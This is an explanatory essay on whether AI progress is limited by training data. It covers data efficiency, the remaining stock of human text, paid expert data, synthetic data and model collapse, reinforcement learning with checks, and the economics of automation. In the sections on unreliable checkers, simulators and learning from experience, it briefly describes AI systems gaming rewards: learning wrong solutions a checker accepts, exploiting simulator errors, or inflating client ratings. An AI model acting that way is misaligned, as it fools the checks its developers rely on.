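Researchers have documented progress in computing efficiency much better than progress in data efficiency. Most of the trends in section 1 are trends in computing efficiency, which is how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of skill. Since training takes about 6*ND* operations, a developer can save computation by using a smaller model or less data. Making each operation faster also saves time, but of these three changes, only using less data improves data efficiency.

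A method can be far more efficient with data while being far less efficient with computation. To match the result of training on 1.3 billion tokens of new text, the largest version of q0 processed 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, about 75 times as many. The paper also reports that q0 needed 56 epochs to reach the loss that an ordinary ensemble reached after 256. Both trained on the same 100 million tokens, so this 4.6-fold improvement saved computation but no data.

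Contests that reward speed therefore rule out some ways of saving data, such as ensembles, slow training methods and hundreds of epochs. Q Labs acknowledges that these contests have still produced real gains in data efficiency, because using less text is one way to finish sooner. Steady progress in computing efficiency is consistent with the third premise of the data-hunger argument, that data efficiency improves slowly. But it may also mean that few people had tried to save data. The Slowrun's tenfold gain within weeks favours the second explanation, at least for small datasets. The increase from tenfold to 12.9-fold over the next three months suggests that the easiest gains came first.

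### Compared with what people need

These savings are far too small to cancel the exposure ratio. With Patel's figure of 200 million tokens for a person and a corpus of 40 trillion, the ratio is 200,000. A tenfold saving reduces it to 20,000, and a twentyfold saving to 10,000. Multiplying the saving from a larger model by the saving from a better recipe would count the benefit of model size twice, because Kim and colleagues' estimate of 5.17 already assumes infinitely large models.

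The exposure ratio overstates what a model needs for any one skill, so a direct comparison is more informative. The Slowrun comes close to a matched-data test. Its 100 million tokens are about 75 million words, which is what a child at the top of Frank's range has heard by about age six, and half of what Patel allows for a whole childhood. After 960 passes through this text, the ensemble correctly answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions and 68% of a set about everyday physical tasks. Guessing would score about 25% and 50%, respectively. An adult who has heard and read two or three times as many words would presumably do much better, though adults have also been to school and handled the objects in the questions. The remaining gap is too large to be explained by the usual training methods' inefficient use of data.

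A factor of ten could matter more for skills on which models are already close to people. After training on 100 million words of text, GPT-BERT scored within a few points of an individual adult on the main BabyLM grammar test. But it had gone through that text many times, so its score already includes part of the available gain.

These methods also save data in a way that is unlike human learning. People do not go over everything they have ever heard 960 times, and Byrnes's objection to counting only real games applies here too, because the repeated passes are an important fact about how the system learns. The experiments therefore do little to weaken the diagnostic version of the data-hunger argument. For the supply version, however, a method does not need to resemble human learning. If a tenfold saving carries over to specialised data, a company could get as much from 1,000 hours of recorded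 work as it would otherwise get from 10,000.

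## How much human data is left

Developers need these savings only if human data is running short. The best-known estimate of how much public text people have written comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which was revised in 2024. The central estimate is now 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues give an 80% chance that developers will be training models on the full amount between 2026 and 2032 if corpora keep growing as they have.

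### Counting the web

Villalobos and colleagues began with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. To estimate the size of Google's index, they searched for 100 words, some common and some rare, and compared the number of results for each word with the share of pages containing it in a large sample of the web. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google returns 250 million results for it, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely between words, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

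An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, so

$$2.5\times10^{11}\ \text{pages}\times 7{,}000\ \text{bytes}\times\tfrac{1}{4}\ \text{token per byte}\approx 4.4\times10^{14}\ \text{tokens}$$

That is 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues ran the calculation many times, drawing each number from its whole range, and got a median of 510 trillion.

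Much of this text is not worth training on. From experiments in which models did best after researchers had discarded much of the web, they concluded that between 10% and 40% of it is usable once the duplicates are gone. They then made an allowance for training on the same text several times, which they thought could multiply its value by three to five. With a fifth of the text kept and a threefold gain from repetition, the result is

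$$510\ \text{trillion}\times 0.2\times 3\approx 306\ \text{trillion tokens}$$

The 300 trillion tokens therefore include repeats. In this example, only about 100 trillion tokens are unique text, and that is the fair number to compare with a corpus without repeats.

The share of usable text is hard to estimate because researchers have no agreed measure of quality and filters keep improving. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes a program trained to find useful knowledge in pages of medium or low quality. The developers also gathered 28% more distinct tokens of code than for their previous model, partly by taking newer copies of code-sharing sites.

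### Why the date moved

The same six researchers had predicted a much earlier date in *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022). They expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. At the time, they counted about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, assuming a roughly even mix of web pages and edited sources such as books and scientific papers.

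Two findings raised the estimated stock of high-quality text from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. Carefully filtered web text trained better models than edited collections did, which multiplied the stock by five, and repeating data did little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. The forecast's median date moved from 2024 to 2028 as a result. The earlier forecast was wrong about what data developers could use, and another change of that kind could move the date again.

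Even in 2022, the researchers saw only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040, based on a poll of colleagues. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10% chance that scaling would stall for this reason. One of the six researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, sounded more worried when he told Fortune (2024) that there was "a serious bottleneck here".

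To estimate future demand for training data, Villalobos and colleagues took 10 trillion tokens as the size of the largest corpora in 2024 and combined two projections. One assumed that corpora would keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. The other was based on how much computation developers could afford and assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, the usual compute-optimal ratio.

Developers exceed this ratio when they train small models on extra text to save on running costs. If a developer trains with *k* times the usual ratio, the number of tokens *D* for a given amount of computation *C* is

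$$C=6ND,\quad \frac{D}{N}=20k\quad\Rightarrow\quad D=\sqrt{\frac{20k\,C}{6}}$$

Training a model with *k* times the usual ratio of text to parameters increases the amount of text required by the square root of *k*. Five times the usual ratio requires 2.2 times as much text. If the amount of text used grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, developers would then use up the available text 11 months sooner. A ratio 100 times the usual one requires ten times as much text and brings the date forward by more than two and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore gave dates of 2027 and 2025 for these two cases. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had about ten times the usual ratio.

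### The forecast in late 2026

The largest corpus among the openly available models in section 2 is Llama 4 Scout's, with 40 trillion tokens. If it grows 2.5 times a year, it reaches 300 trillion in

$$t=\frac{\ln(300/40)}{\ln 2.5}\approx 2.2\ \text{years}$$

The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the 90% interval and for two other growth rates. These are 3.7 times a year, which Epoch AI gives in a later analysis of language corpora, and 1.7 times a year, which is roughly the recent rate at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

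| Stock of text | 1.7 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 3.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 1.7 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| 300 trillion tokens | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 6.1 years | 3.5 years | 2.5 years |

Because demand for text grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated stock has a limited effect on when it runs out. If demand multiplies by 2.5 each year, ten times as much text would last only two and a half years longer. New writing would add even less time. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web grows by at most 10% a year, which would add three months to the central figure.

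If training corpora had grown 2.5 times a year since Llama 4 Scout came out in April 2025, the largest would have reached about 160 trillion tokens by October 2026 and would reach 300 trillion in mid-2027. The corpora that developers have disclosed are far smaller, and none has passed Llama 4 Scout's total. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), up from 14.8 trillion for V3 a year and a half earlier. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion.

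This could mean that good text is getting scarce, or that these developers lack the computation for larger corpora or prefer to use it for later stages of training. If the top of Patel's range, hundreds of trillions of tokens, is right, some of the companies that keep their totals secret have already reached the central estimate. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only 23 trillion for a smaller version released on the same day. The difference is so large that the higher number looks more like a rough estimate than a count.

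Token totals have also become a worse guide to how much human text a model was trained on. Pretraining for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a group of six open models, used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. DeepSeek, by contrast, removes mass-produced machine-written pages from its web data, so some of the web's recent growth does not add to its supply of text. Token totals also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a method that can turn several common words into one token, and its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under the other methods its developers compared.

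Rogelberg (2025) reported Elon Musk's claim that AI models had used up all human-made data, and Ilya Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* calls this view the wrong way to think about the situation. Musk's claim is false if it includes private messages and unpublished documents. It is more plausible for high-quality public text, since 40 trillion tokens would be about 40% of the distinct text left after filtering in the example above.

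Developers may also lose access to text that still exists. The *Nature* feature *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (2025) reports that more and more sites are blocking the programs that collect training data or forbidding this collection in their terms. Licences can restore some of this access, and DeepSeek lists both the public web and data licensed from third parties as sources. An archive of books or journals may be valuable for its quality even if it adds few tokens to a corpus of 30 trillion.

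Progress would continue for a while after developers used up the public text. They could train larger models on the same text, and Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as a hundredfold increase in computation with unlimited text. The gains would then level off, as the scaling law in section 7 implies.

### Private text, pictures and speech

The 300 trillion tokens cover only public text. Villalobos and colleagues also made rough estimates for other sources, without adjusting for quality or repetition.

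| Source | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|
| Indexed web | 510 trillion |
| Closed platforms, such as Facebook | 760 trillion |
| Instant messages | over 1,000 trillion |
| Email | 625 trillion a year |
| Images | 300 trillion |
| Video | 1,350 trillion |

The figure for closed platforms could easily be off by a factor of ten. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text four platforms hold, divided each amount by the platform's share of web traffic, and averaged the results, which ranged from 140 trillion tokens for Reddit to 3,000 trillion for Facebook. Their figure for messages is probably too low. They assume people send 100 billion messages a day, averaging 5.66 words, which they convert to 4.5 tokens. Their own rule of 0.8 words per token gives about seven tokens per message, which would raise the yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to 260 trillion.

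Villalobos and colleagues calculate that training on closed platforms and messages as well as the web would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use most of this text, because its writers did not expect anyone to train AI on it and several competing companies own it. Much of it is also small talk, which is a poor source for learning medicine or engineering.

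The amount of image and video data left depends on how many text tokens an image is worth. One study put the information in an image at a minimum of three tokens, while image models often use hundreds. Villalobos and colleagues chose 30 as a compromise and treated each second of video as one image. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube every year, so ten years of uploads come to 300 trillion tokens. The paper gives 100 trillion, which makes its total for all video too low by its own assumptions. At 300 tokens an image, the ten-year total would be ten times as large. But nobody knows how much a language model would learn from most of this video, and the results in section 4 show that one network can learn a great deal from the same hours of video that teach another very little.

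Recorded speech adds fairly little data. Even if people talked without a break at 150 words a minute in every video on YouTube, a year's uploads would contain about 3 trillion tokens of speech. Ten years' uploads would contain about 30 trillion, a tenth of the estimate for public text. Most speech is never recorded, including nearly all of the therapy sessions in Bouchard's example.

Public records of people using software are even scarcer because, as Reed points out, people write advice about a task but seldom record the steps. Developers therefore add "agentic data", step-by-step records of tasks carried out with software tools. DeepSeek added these records to V4's training after the main part of pretraining, and *K2-Horizon* also describes introducing them before the final training stages. Employers could record far more of this work, but they would need their staff's consent and would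 have to keep clients' information out of the recordings. Otherwise, developers have to commission the records or generate them with machines.

### Data made to order

Paying people to write ordinary text would cost too much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers instead pay experts for small amounts of text they cannot find elsewhere.

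The market for this work has grown quickly. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI companies, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by Weinberg and Hornstein (*Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*). About 91% of the $614 million came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as chatbots. The research firm Sacra estimates that by the end of October Mercor was earning at a rate of $3 billion a year, up from $35 million at the end of 2024 (*Mercor*).

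Its competitor Handshake began as a job site for graduates. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg put its gross revenue from AI training at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Surge AI already had annual revenue of more than $1 billion in mid-2025. The three companies' figures add up to about $5 billion a year, though they come from different dates and the largest is an outside estimate.

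The experts write tasks, example solutions, explanations of their reasoning, and rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain. A lawyer's rubric for reviewing a supply contract might give two points for finding the clause that lets the supplier raise prices and deduct one for citing a law that does not apply. A model can use the rubric to score thousands of attempts during reinforcement learning, so an hour the lawyer spends on a rubric provides much more training than an hour spent only on writing an example.

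The amount of text is tiny. If an expert costs $100 an hour, $5 billion pays for 50 million hours, or 25,000 people working full time for a year. At 1,000 words an hour, they would write 50 billion words, less than 0.025% of the 300 trillion tokens. The number of tokens is a poor measure of this data's value, which lies in judgements that people rarely publish.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel takes the hundreds of experts used to teach models each skill as a sign of how much data the models need. He cites job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to draft securities filings, and consultants to write up market research. He asks readers to imagine needing decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of exercises to learn to polish a Word file.

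Spending on experts shows how much data companies choose to buy, which may be more than a model needs. A company may hire 300 lawyers because it wants its model to handle 300 kinds of contract, more than most individual lawyers could handle. It may also want several opinions on each answer. Measuring how much a model needs would require training the same model on the work of one, ten and a hundred experts and comparing the results with what a trainee learns from the same material. Without such a test, the spending is suggestive evidence for premise 1 of the data-hunger argument, and weaker evidence than the matched-data tests.

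The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes the same process in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He writes that progress became harder once developers had used nearly all the open information on the web. To improve a model's knowledge of a particular programming language or area of finance, a team now has to find or generate a lot of data on it, then clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers build many simulated environments in which it can practise a narrow set of tasks. Ng agrees with Patel that people generalise far better from far less data. He still expects rapid progress to continue, because the many small improvements add up and models generalise to some extent. But he rejects the idea that language models will lead to AGI in just a few years.

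The growth in spending is also evidence against premise 2, that nobody can supply the missing data in time. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that leading developers spent far more on computation than on data, and predicted that this would reverse if data became the bottleneck. Since then Mercor's revenue has grown more than eightyfold in under two years, if Sacra is right. Suppose a skill takes 300 experts three months of full-time work, about 500 hours each. At $100 an hour that costs $15 million, and $5 billion would pay for more than 300 such skills a year. This estimate rests on guesses, but it shows that a skill can require far more data than a human would need and still be affordable for a company that sells it to millions of users.

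This works best for common tasks that take hours and have results an expert can check. It works less well for procedures that only one firm uses, where a developer could not spread $15 million over many customers, or for skills that very few people have. Long projects are a problem even for a well-funded developer. A lawyer can produce several contract reviews in a day, but a company that wants a complete record of a two-year construction project has to wait two years, unless somebody kept a detailed record of an earlier one.

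## Data that machines generate

When nobody has recorded a skill and experts cost too much, a developer can have a machine produce the training data. Models can write text, programs can check a model's attempts at a problem, and systems can practise in simulators. A model can learn something new from data it made itself if something outside the model checks the results. Without such a check, the text it generates teaches it almost nothing new, though that text can still help.

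### Training on a predecessor's text

In the best-known warning about generated text, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each new model trains on the previous model's output. They called the result model collapse. Rare things disappear from the output first, and after enough generations the output covers a narrow range and bears little resemblance to the original data.

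This would happen even to a perfect learner. Suppose one document in a corpus of 1,000 mentions a rare disease. A model that had learned the corpus perfectly would mention the disease once in 1,000 documents on average. If it writes a new corpus of 1,000 documents, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

A model trained only on that corpus can't learn about the disease, and neither can its successors. Real networks also make mistakes of their own, which later generations inherit.

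Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. The models got worse over the generations, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new text doesn't usually replace old text, because the web keeps most of its old pages. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. The loss rose when each model's stories replaced the previous ones in the training data, but it stayed the same or fell when the researchers kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones.

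They also proved a version of this for linear regression, where one can calculate the error exactly. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If all the data is kept, the newest batch at generation *i* is only 1/*i* of the total and adds only about 1/*i*² to the squared error. These additions sum to roughly 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. The table shows roughly how the error grows, with the first model's error set to 1.

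| Generations | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The middle column shows that generating more text slows the damage but does not stop it, so the original data has to stay in the training data.

Keeping the real data may not always be enough. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own tests with a face generator, the error still rose slowly, and later faces lost details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that too much accumulated synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. However, the experiments by Shumailov and by Gerstgrasser used generated text without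 selecting it, as developers can. Model collapse is a good reason to keep human text and filter generated text, but it doesn't show that synthetic text is useless.

### Rewriting what people wrote

The simplest useful kind of synthetic text is a rewritten version of a human document. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. A separate model with about a billion parameters then rephrased each document or turned it into another form. For example, it turned a sentence on the origin of the Delphi method into a question and answer about where the method came from.

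They trained this rewriter by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source and text the main model had not yet learned. Whenever the main model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and used it to produce a fresh version of the corpus. The rewrites were worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much distinct text as repeating the originals. For the two larger models, training on the rewrites worked better than training on an equal amount of new web text.

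The rewriter had been pretrained on much more text than the models it helped, so some of the benefit may have come from its extra knowledge. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic data at larger scale, gives some evidence against this explanation. It reports that the quality of the rewriting model does not predict the quality of the data it produces. If the rewriter's extra knowledge were the main source of the gains, better rewriters should produce better data.

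Yang, Zhang and colleagues largely removed the outside teacher in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025). They first used a small outside model to help find pairs of related documents in a corpus, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They then trained a model already pretrained on the corpus to write the second document of each pair when given the first. This model wrote new documents from samples of the whole corpus, and they trained a fresh model on the old and new text together.

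The new documents were more than paraphrases. For example, the model wrote an essay on espresso machines and beans from a forum post that compared coffee houses in San Diego. The table compares average accuracy on six sets of questions. The models in each row processed the same total number of tokens, but those in the last column had 10 to 20 times as much distinct human text.

| Model and distinct human text | Repetition only | With generated text | With much more human text |
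|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| 6 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The generated text produced between 42% and 58% of the gain from more human text. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* reports up to 60% of the gain from 20 times as much data. It is the conference version of the paper and added the larger model. But for the two rows with 50 billion tokens, the researchers had only 482 billion distinct tokens for the comparison, about ten times as many. They defend this with a smaller test in which training twice on 200 billion tokens worked about as well as training once on 400 billion.

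Sixty per cent of the gain also corresponds to much less than sixty per cent of the data. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of distinct text, 42% of the gain from a 20-fold increase corresponds to 20<sup>0.42</sup>, or about 3.5 times as much text. For the 6-billion-parameter model, with its roughly tenfold increase, the same conversion gives about 3.7. Both figures are rough, because gains of a point or two vary a lot between tests. They are close to the low end of Yu and Xiong's range.

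The generated documents also contained factual errors more often than the human-written ones. An automated check found errors in 15.1% of the documents from the smallest experiment and 6.5% of those from the largest, compared with 1.8% of the human-written documents.

### Where the new information comes from

If the rewriter has seen only the corpus, its text can't contain more information about the world than the corpus does. Information theory states this as an inequality. If *W* is the world, *D* the human text and *S* the synthetic text made from it, then

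$$I(W;S)\le I(W;D)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. No amount of rewriting can reveal the result of an experiment that nobody wrote down.

But the inequality concerns what the text contains, and a network may learn only part of that. For example, Yang and colleagues note that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A". A person who understood the first sentence would learn nothing from the second, but a document that states the fact the other way round is useful training data for the network, even though a computer could have produced it from the first. Yang and colleagues think their method works only because today's networks are poor at making such connections, and that a better design might relate the paper to the code without help.

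This supports the diagnostic version of the data-hunger argument, since it points to something people do with text that networks do badly. It also weakens the supply version, because developers can partly make up for the weakness with computation.

When a stronger model rewrites training text for a weaker one, it can add facts that the original text lacks. According to Yang and colleagues, synthetic text from a strong model can be up to seven times as effective as real text, but the weaker model's improvement soon levels off near the stronger model's ability. Training on stronger models' output may explain why weaker developers catch up so quickly. *The data black hole at the center of AI* cites an estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, and Patel suggests that rivals can extract training data from a model by querying it. The developer of the leading model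 still has to find data elsewhere.

Synthetic data can help even when it contains no facts. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on patterns of changing grids before showing them any text. Each grid had 12 by 12 cells in ten possible states. At every step, a small neural network with random parameters determined each cell's next state from its neighbours. The researchers discarded sequences that were too easy to compress, turned the rest into tokens and trained the model to predict the next token. Every sequence had its own rule, so memorising grids from other sequences didn't help. The model had to infer the rule from the grids it had just seen, which is a form of in-context learning.

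After training on only 164 million of these tokens, models learned ordinary text, mathematics and code 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, and their final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 4% to 6% lower. With a speed-up of 1.6, a model with 3 billion parameters needs about 61 billion tokens to reach the result that otherwise took 98 billion. Training first on the grids also helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. Effects on reasoning tests were mostly small. On one set of school mathematics problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

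The grids give the network a better prior (in the sense of section 5), mostly through its attention layers. But they save far too little data to explain the human advantage.

### Attempts that a program can check

A check can add information that the model's own text lacks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses this fact and works as follows.

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with a known result, code with a set of tests, or proofs in a formal language.
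2. The model writes many attempts at each problem. Because it chooses tokens partly at random, the attempts differ.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method Patel mentions, the size of the adjustment for attempt *i* depends on how its reward *r* compares with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

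$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average. It still has a 37% chance of failing all 1,000, by the same arithmetic as for the rare disease. If exactly one try succeeds, the mean reward is 0.001 and the standard deviation is about 0.032. The success then gets a weight of about +32 and each failure about −0.03, so the update mostly teaches the model to repeat what worked. If the model never solves the problem, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, however many times it tries.

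The check provides the new information. The model might already have produced the correct solution among 999 wrong ones, but it couldn't identify it. Once training has made that solution common, the model may be able to solve slightly harder problems, and the process can continue beyond anything in the human examples.

### What it costs

This information is expensive. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written several essays on the economics of AI training, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning yields very little information for the computation it uses. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average is

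$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when *p* is one half and 0.011 bits when *p* is 1 in 1,000. An attempt may be 10,000 tokens long, and the model gets the mark only after writing all of it. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token of human text. At the loss of 2.47 in section 7's example, a token carries about 3.6 bits, so 10,000 tokens carry about 36,000 bits.

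Ord also argues that developers could scale up reinforcement learning cheaply only because it began as a tiny share of the cost of training. Using ten times as much raises the total cost by 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total, but multiplies it by 5.5 if it starts at half. Bouchard cites Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

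This pessimistic estimate assumes that the method stays as inefficient as it was. The computation needed for each success depends heavily on the starting model. If better pretraining raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, each success takes a hundredth of the computation. Bits are also an imperfect measure of the data's value, since much of the information in human text is about wording, while the single bit from a check indicates whether a solution works.

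Results in mathematics have been much better than one would expect from Ord's argument. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult problems whose answers a program can check. When its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% and that Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated.

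The two scores come from different versions of the problem set. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) is a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50, released after Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would be only about 9% on the rest. A bigger concern is that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, though its models also have a strong record on other mathematics.

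Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the rise came from training on checked attempts rather than from a larger model, better text or more reasoning time. But mathematics suits this kind of training unusually well, and progress in it has been among the fastest. It is also a clear case of machine-made data replacing human data, since people have published few step-by-step solutions to problems this hard.

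### When the check is unreliable

The method depends on a checker that is accurate and inexpensive to run. Suppose again that 1 attempt in 1,000 is correct. A checker that wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad attempts passes about as many wrong solutions as right ones. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad attempts, it passes about 50 wrong solutions for every right one, and training teaches the model to produce the kinds of wrong solutions that the checker accepts. A program that verifies formal proofs makes almost no such mistakes, while a model that grades legal memos against an expert's rubric makes more.

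The same error rate does less harm when the model is already good. If half of all attempts are correct, a checker that accepts 5% of wrong solutions passes only one wrong solution for every 20 right ones. Developers can therefore use imperfect checks to improve a skill the model mostly has, but they need very accurate ones to find correct solutions to problems the model rarely solves.

### Practice in a simulated world

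Many skills involve acting in the physical world, where each attempt takes time and failures can be dangerous. In a simulator, attempts are faster and failures are harmless. Programmers can write a simulator by hand, or a network can learn one from recordings. The system that played Atari games after two hours of experience (section 6) used a learned simulator.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a system that learned its simulator entirely from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft. In this game, players dig for materials and build tools from them. A network first learned to predict how the screen would change after each mouse movement and key press. The system then learned to imitate the players and to predict when they completed a task, such as making an iron pickaxe. Finally, it practised by reinforcement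 learning inside the simulator, with those task predictions as its rewards.

When the researchers put it into the real game, which it had never played, it obtained diamonds, a task that can take more than 20,000 actions from an empty start. However, it succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, and 2,500 hours is far more than a person needs to learn to find a diamond. The result is better evidence that simulation is useful than that machines can learn from as little data as people do. A robot developer with a fixed set of recordings could use the same approach to get more out of them, without risking a robot in every trial.

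Errors in the simulator limit how far this can go. If it predicts each step correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets 1,000 steps in a row right only 37% of the time. Practicing in short stretches that start from recorded situations reduces this problem. But reinforcement learning also trains the system to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If monsters in the simulated game sometimes vanish when the player looks away, the system will learn to turn its back on them, which won't work in the real game. Developers can find such mistakes only by comparing the simulator with more real data.

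### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think AI systems' own experience will become their main source of training data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that the strongest systems are running out of human data that can improve them, and that imitating people can't take a system beyond what people already know. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

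They want systems to learn from the results of their own actions over months or years. The rewards would be measurements instead of a person's opinion of the answer. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. If this worked widely, it would answer the supply version of the data-hunger argument, because a system would produce the data it needed as it operated.

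For many skills, though, measuring success is slow and noisy. If a change in an AI therapist's approach raised the recovery rate from 50% to 52%, detecting the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take about 10,000 clients in each of two groups, and the results would come only after treatment ends. A company with millions of users could find that many clients, but it could hardly let the therapist try a thousand approaches on them if 999 fail. It would also need an agreed measure of recovery that the system couldn't improve by, for instance, persuading clients to give higher ratings.

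Experience also rarely replaces human data completely. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games because even random play sometimes ends in checkmate, which gave it early successes to learn from. Random text practically never contains a proof of a difficult theorem, so AlphaProof started from human proofs and language models start from human text. But a model can need much less human data when that data only has to make it succeed occasionally, not master the skill. This considerably weakens premise 2 of the data-hunger argument for mathematics and programming. It weakens the premise much less for therapy or negotiation, where a model may sometimes do very well but no easy check can identify the attempts worth repeating.

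## What the gap implies for forecasts of human-level AI

The shortage of data for skills such as therapy and negotiation will delay human-level AI less if a machine can work as well as a person without learning as efficiently. For much of the economy it can, because a developer pays for training once and every copy of the model can use the result.

### One training bill for every copy

In a hypothetical case, teaching a model an office skill costs $20 million in expert data and computation, and each use saves $5 compared with paying a person, after the cost of running the model. The developer breaks even after 20 million ÷ 5 = 4 million uses. If people do the task 40 million times a year, that takes about five weeks. If they do it 10,000 times a year, the saving is $50,000 a year, and breaking even would take 400 years.

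The task also has to stay the same for long enough. If each use saves *s* dollars, people do the task *u* times a year and it stays the same for *T* years, training at a cost of *C* is worthwhile when

$$s\times u\times T>C$$

The table applies this to four tasks, again with invented numbers and a training cost of $20 million.

| Task | Saving per use | Uses a year | Time to break even | Task stays the same for | Worth training? |
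|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking expense claims | $5 | 40 million | 5 weeks | 5 years | Yes |
| One city's planning applications | $5 | 10,000 | 400 years | 5 years | No |
| Tax returns under rules that change yearly | $5 | 3 million | 16 months | 1 year | No |
| Legal checks before company mergers | $20,000 | 5,000 | 10 weeks | 3 years | Yes |

Even a system that learns very inefficiently could therefore automate common, stable work. Work is protected if it is rare, varies between workplaces, or changes before the training has paid for itself. Rarity protects only cheap tasks, though. The merger checks are expensive enough that automating them recovers the training cost after just 1,000 uses.

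Better data efficiency would make more work worth automating. If training costs fall in proportion to the data, a tenfold improvement would cut the cost to $2 million, which the city would still need 40 years to recover on its planning applications. Recovering the cost in two years would require a 200-fold improvement, which would bring it down to $100,000.

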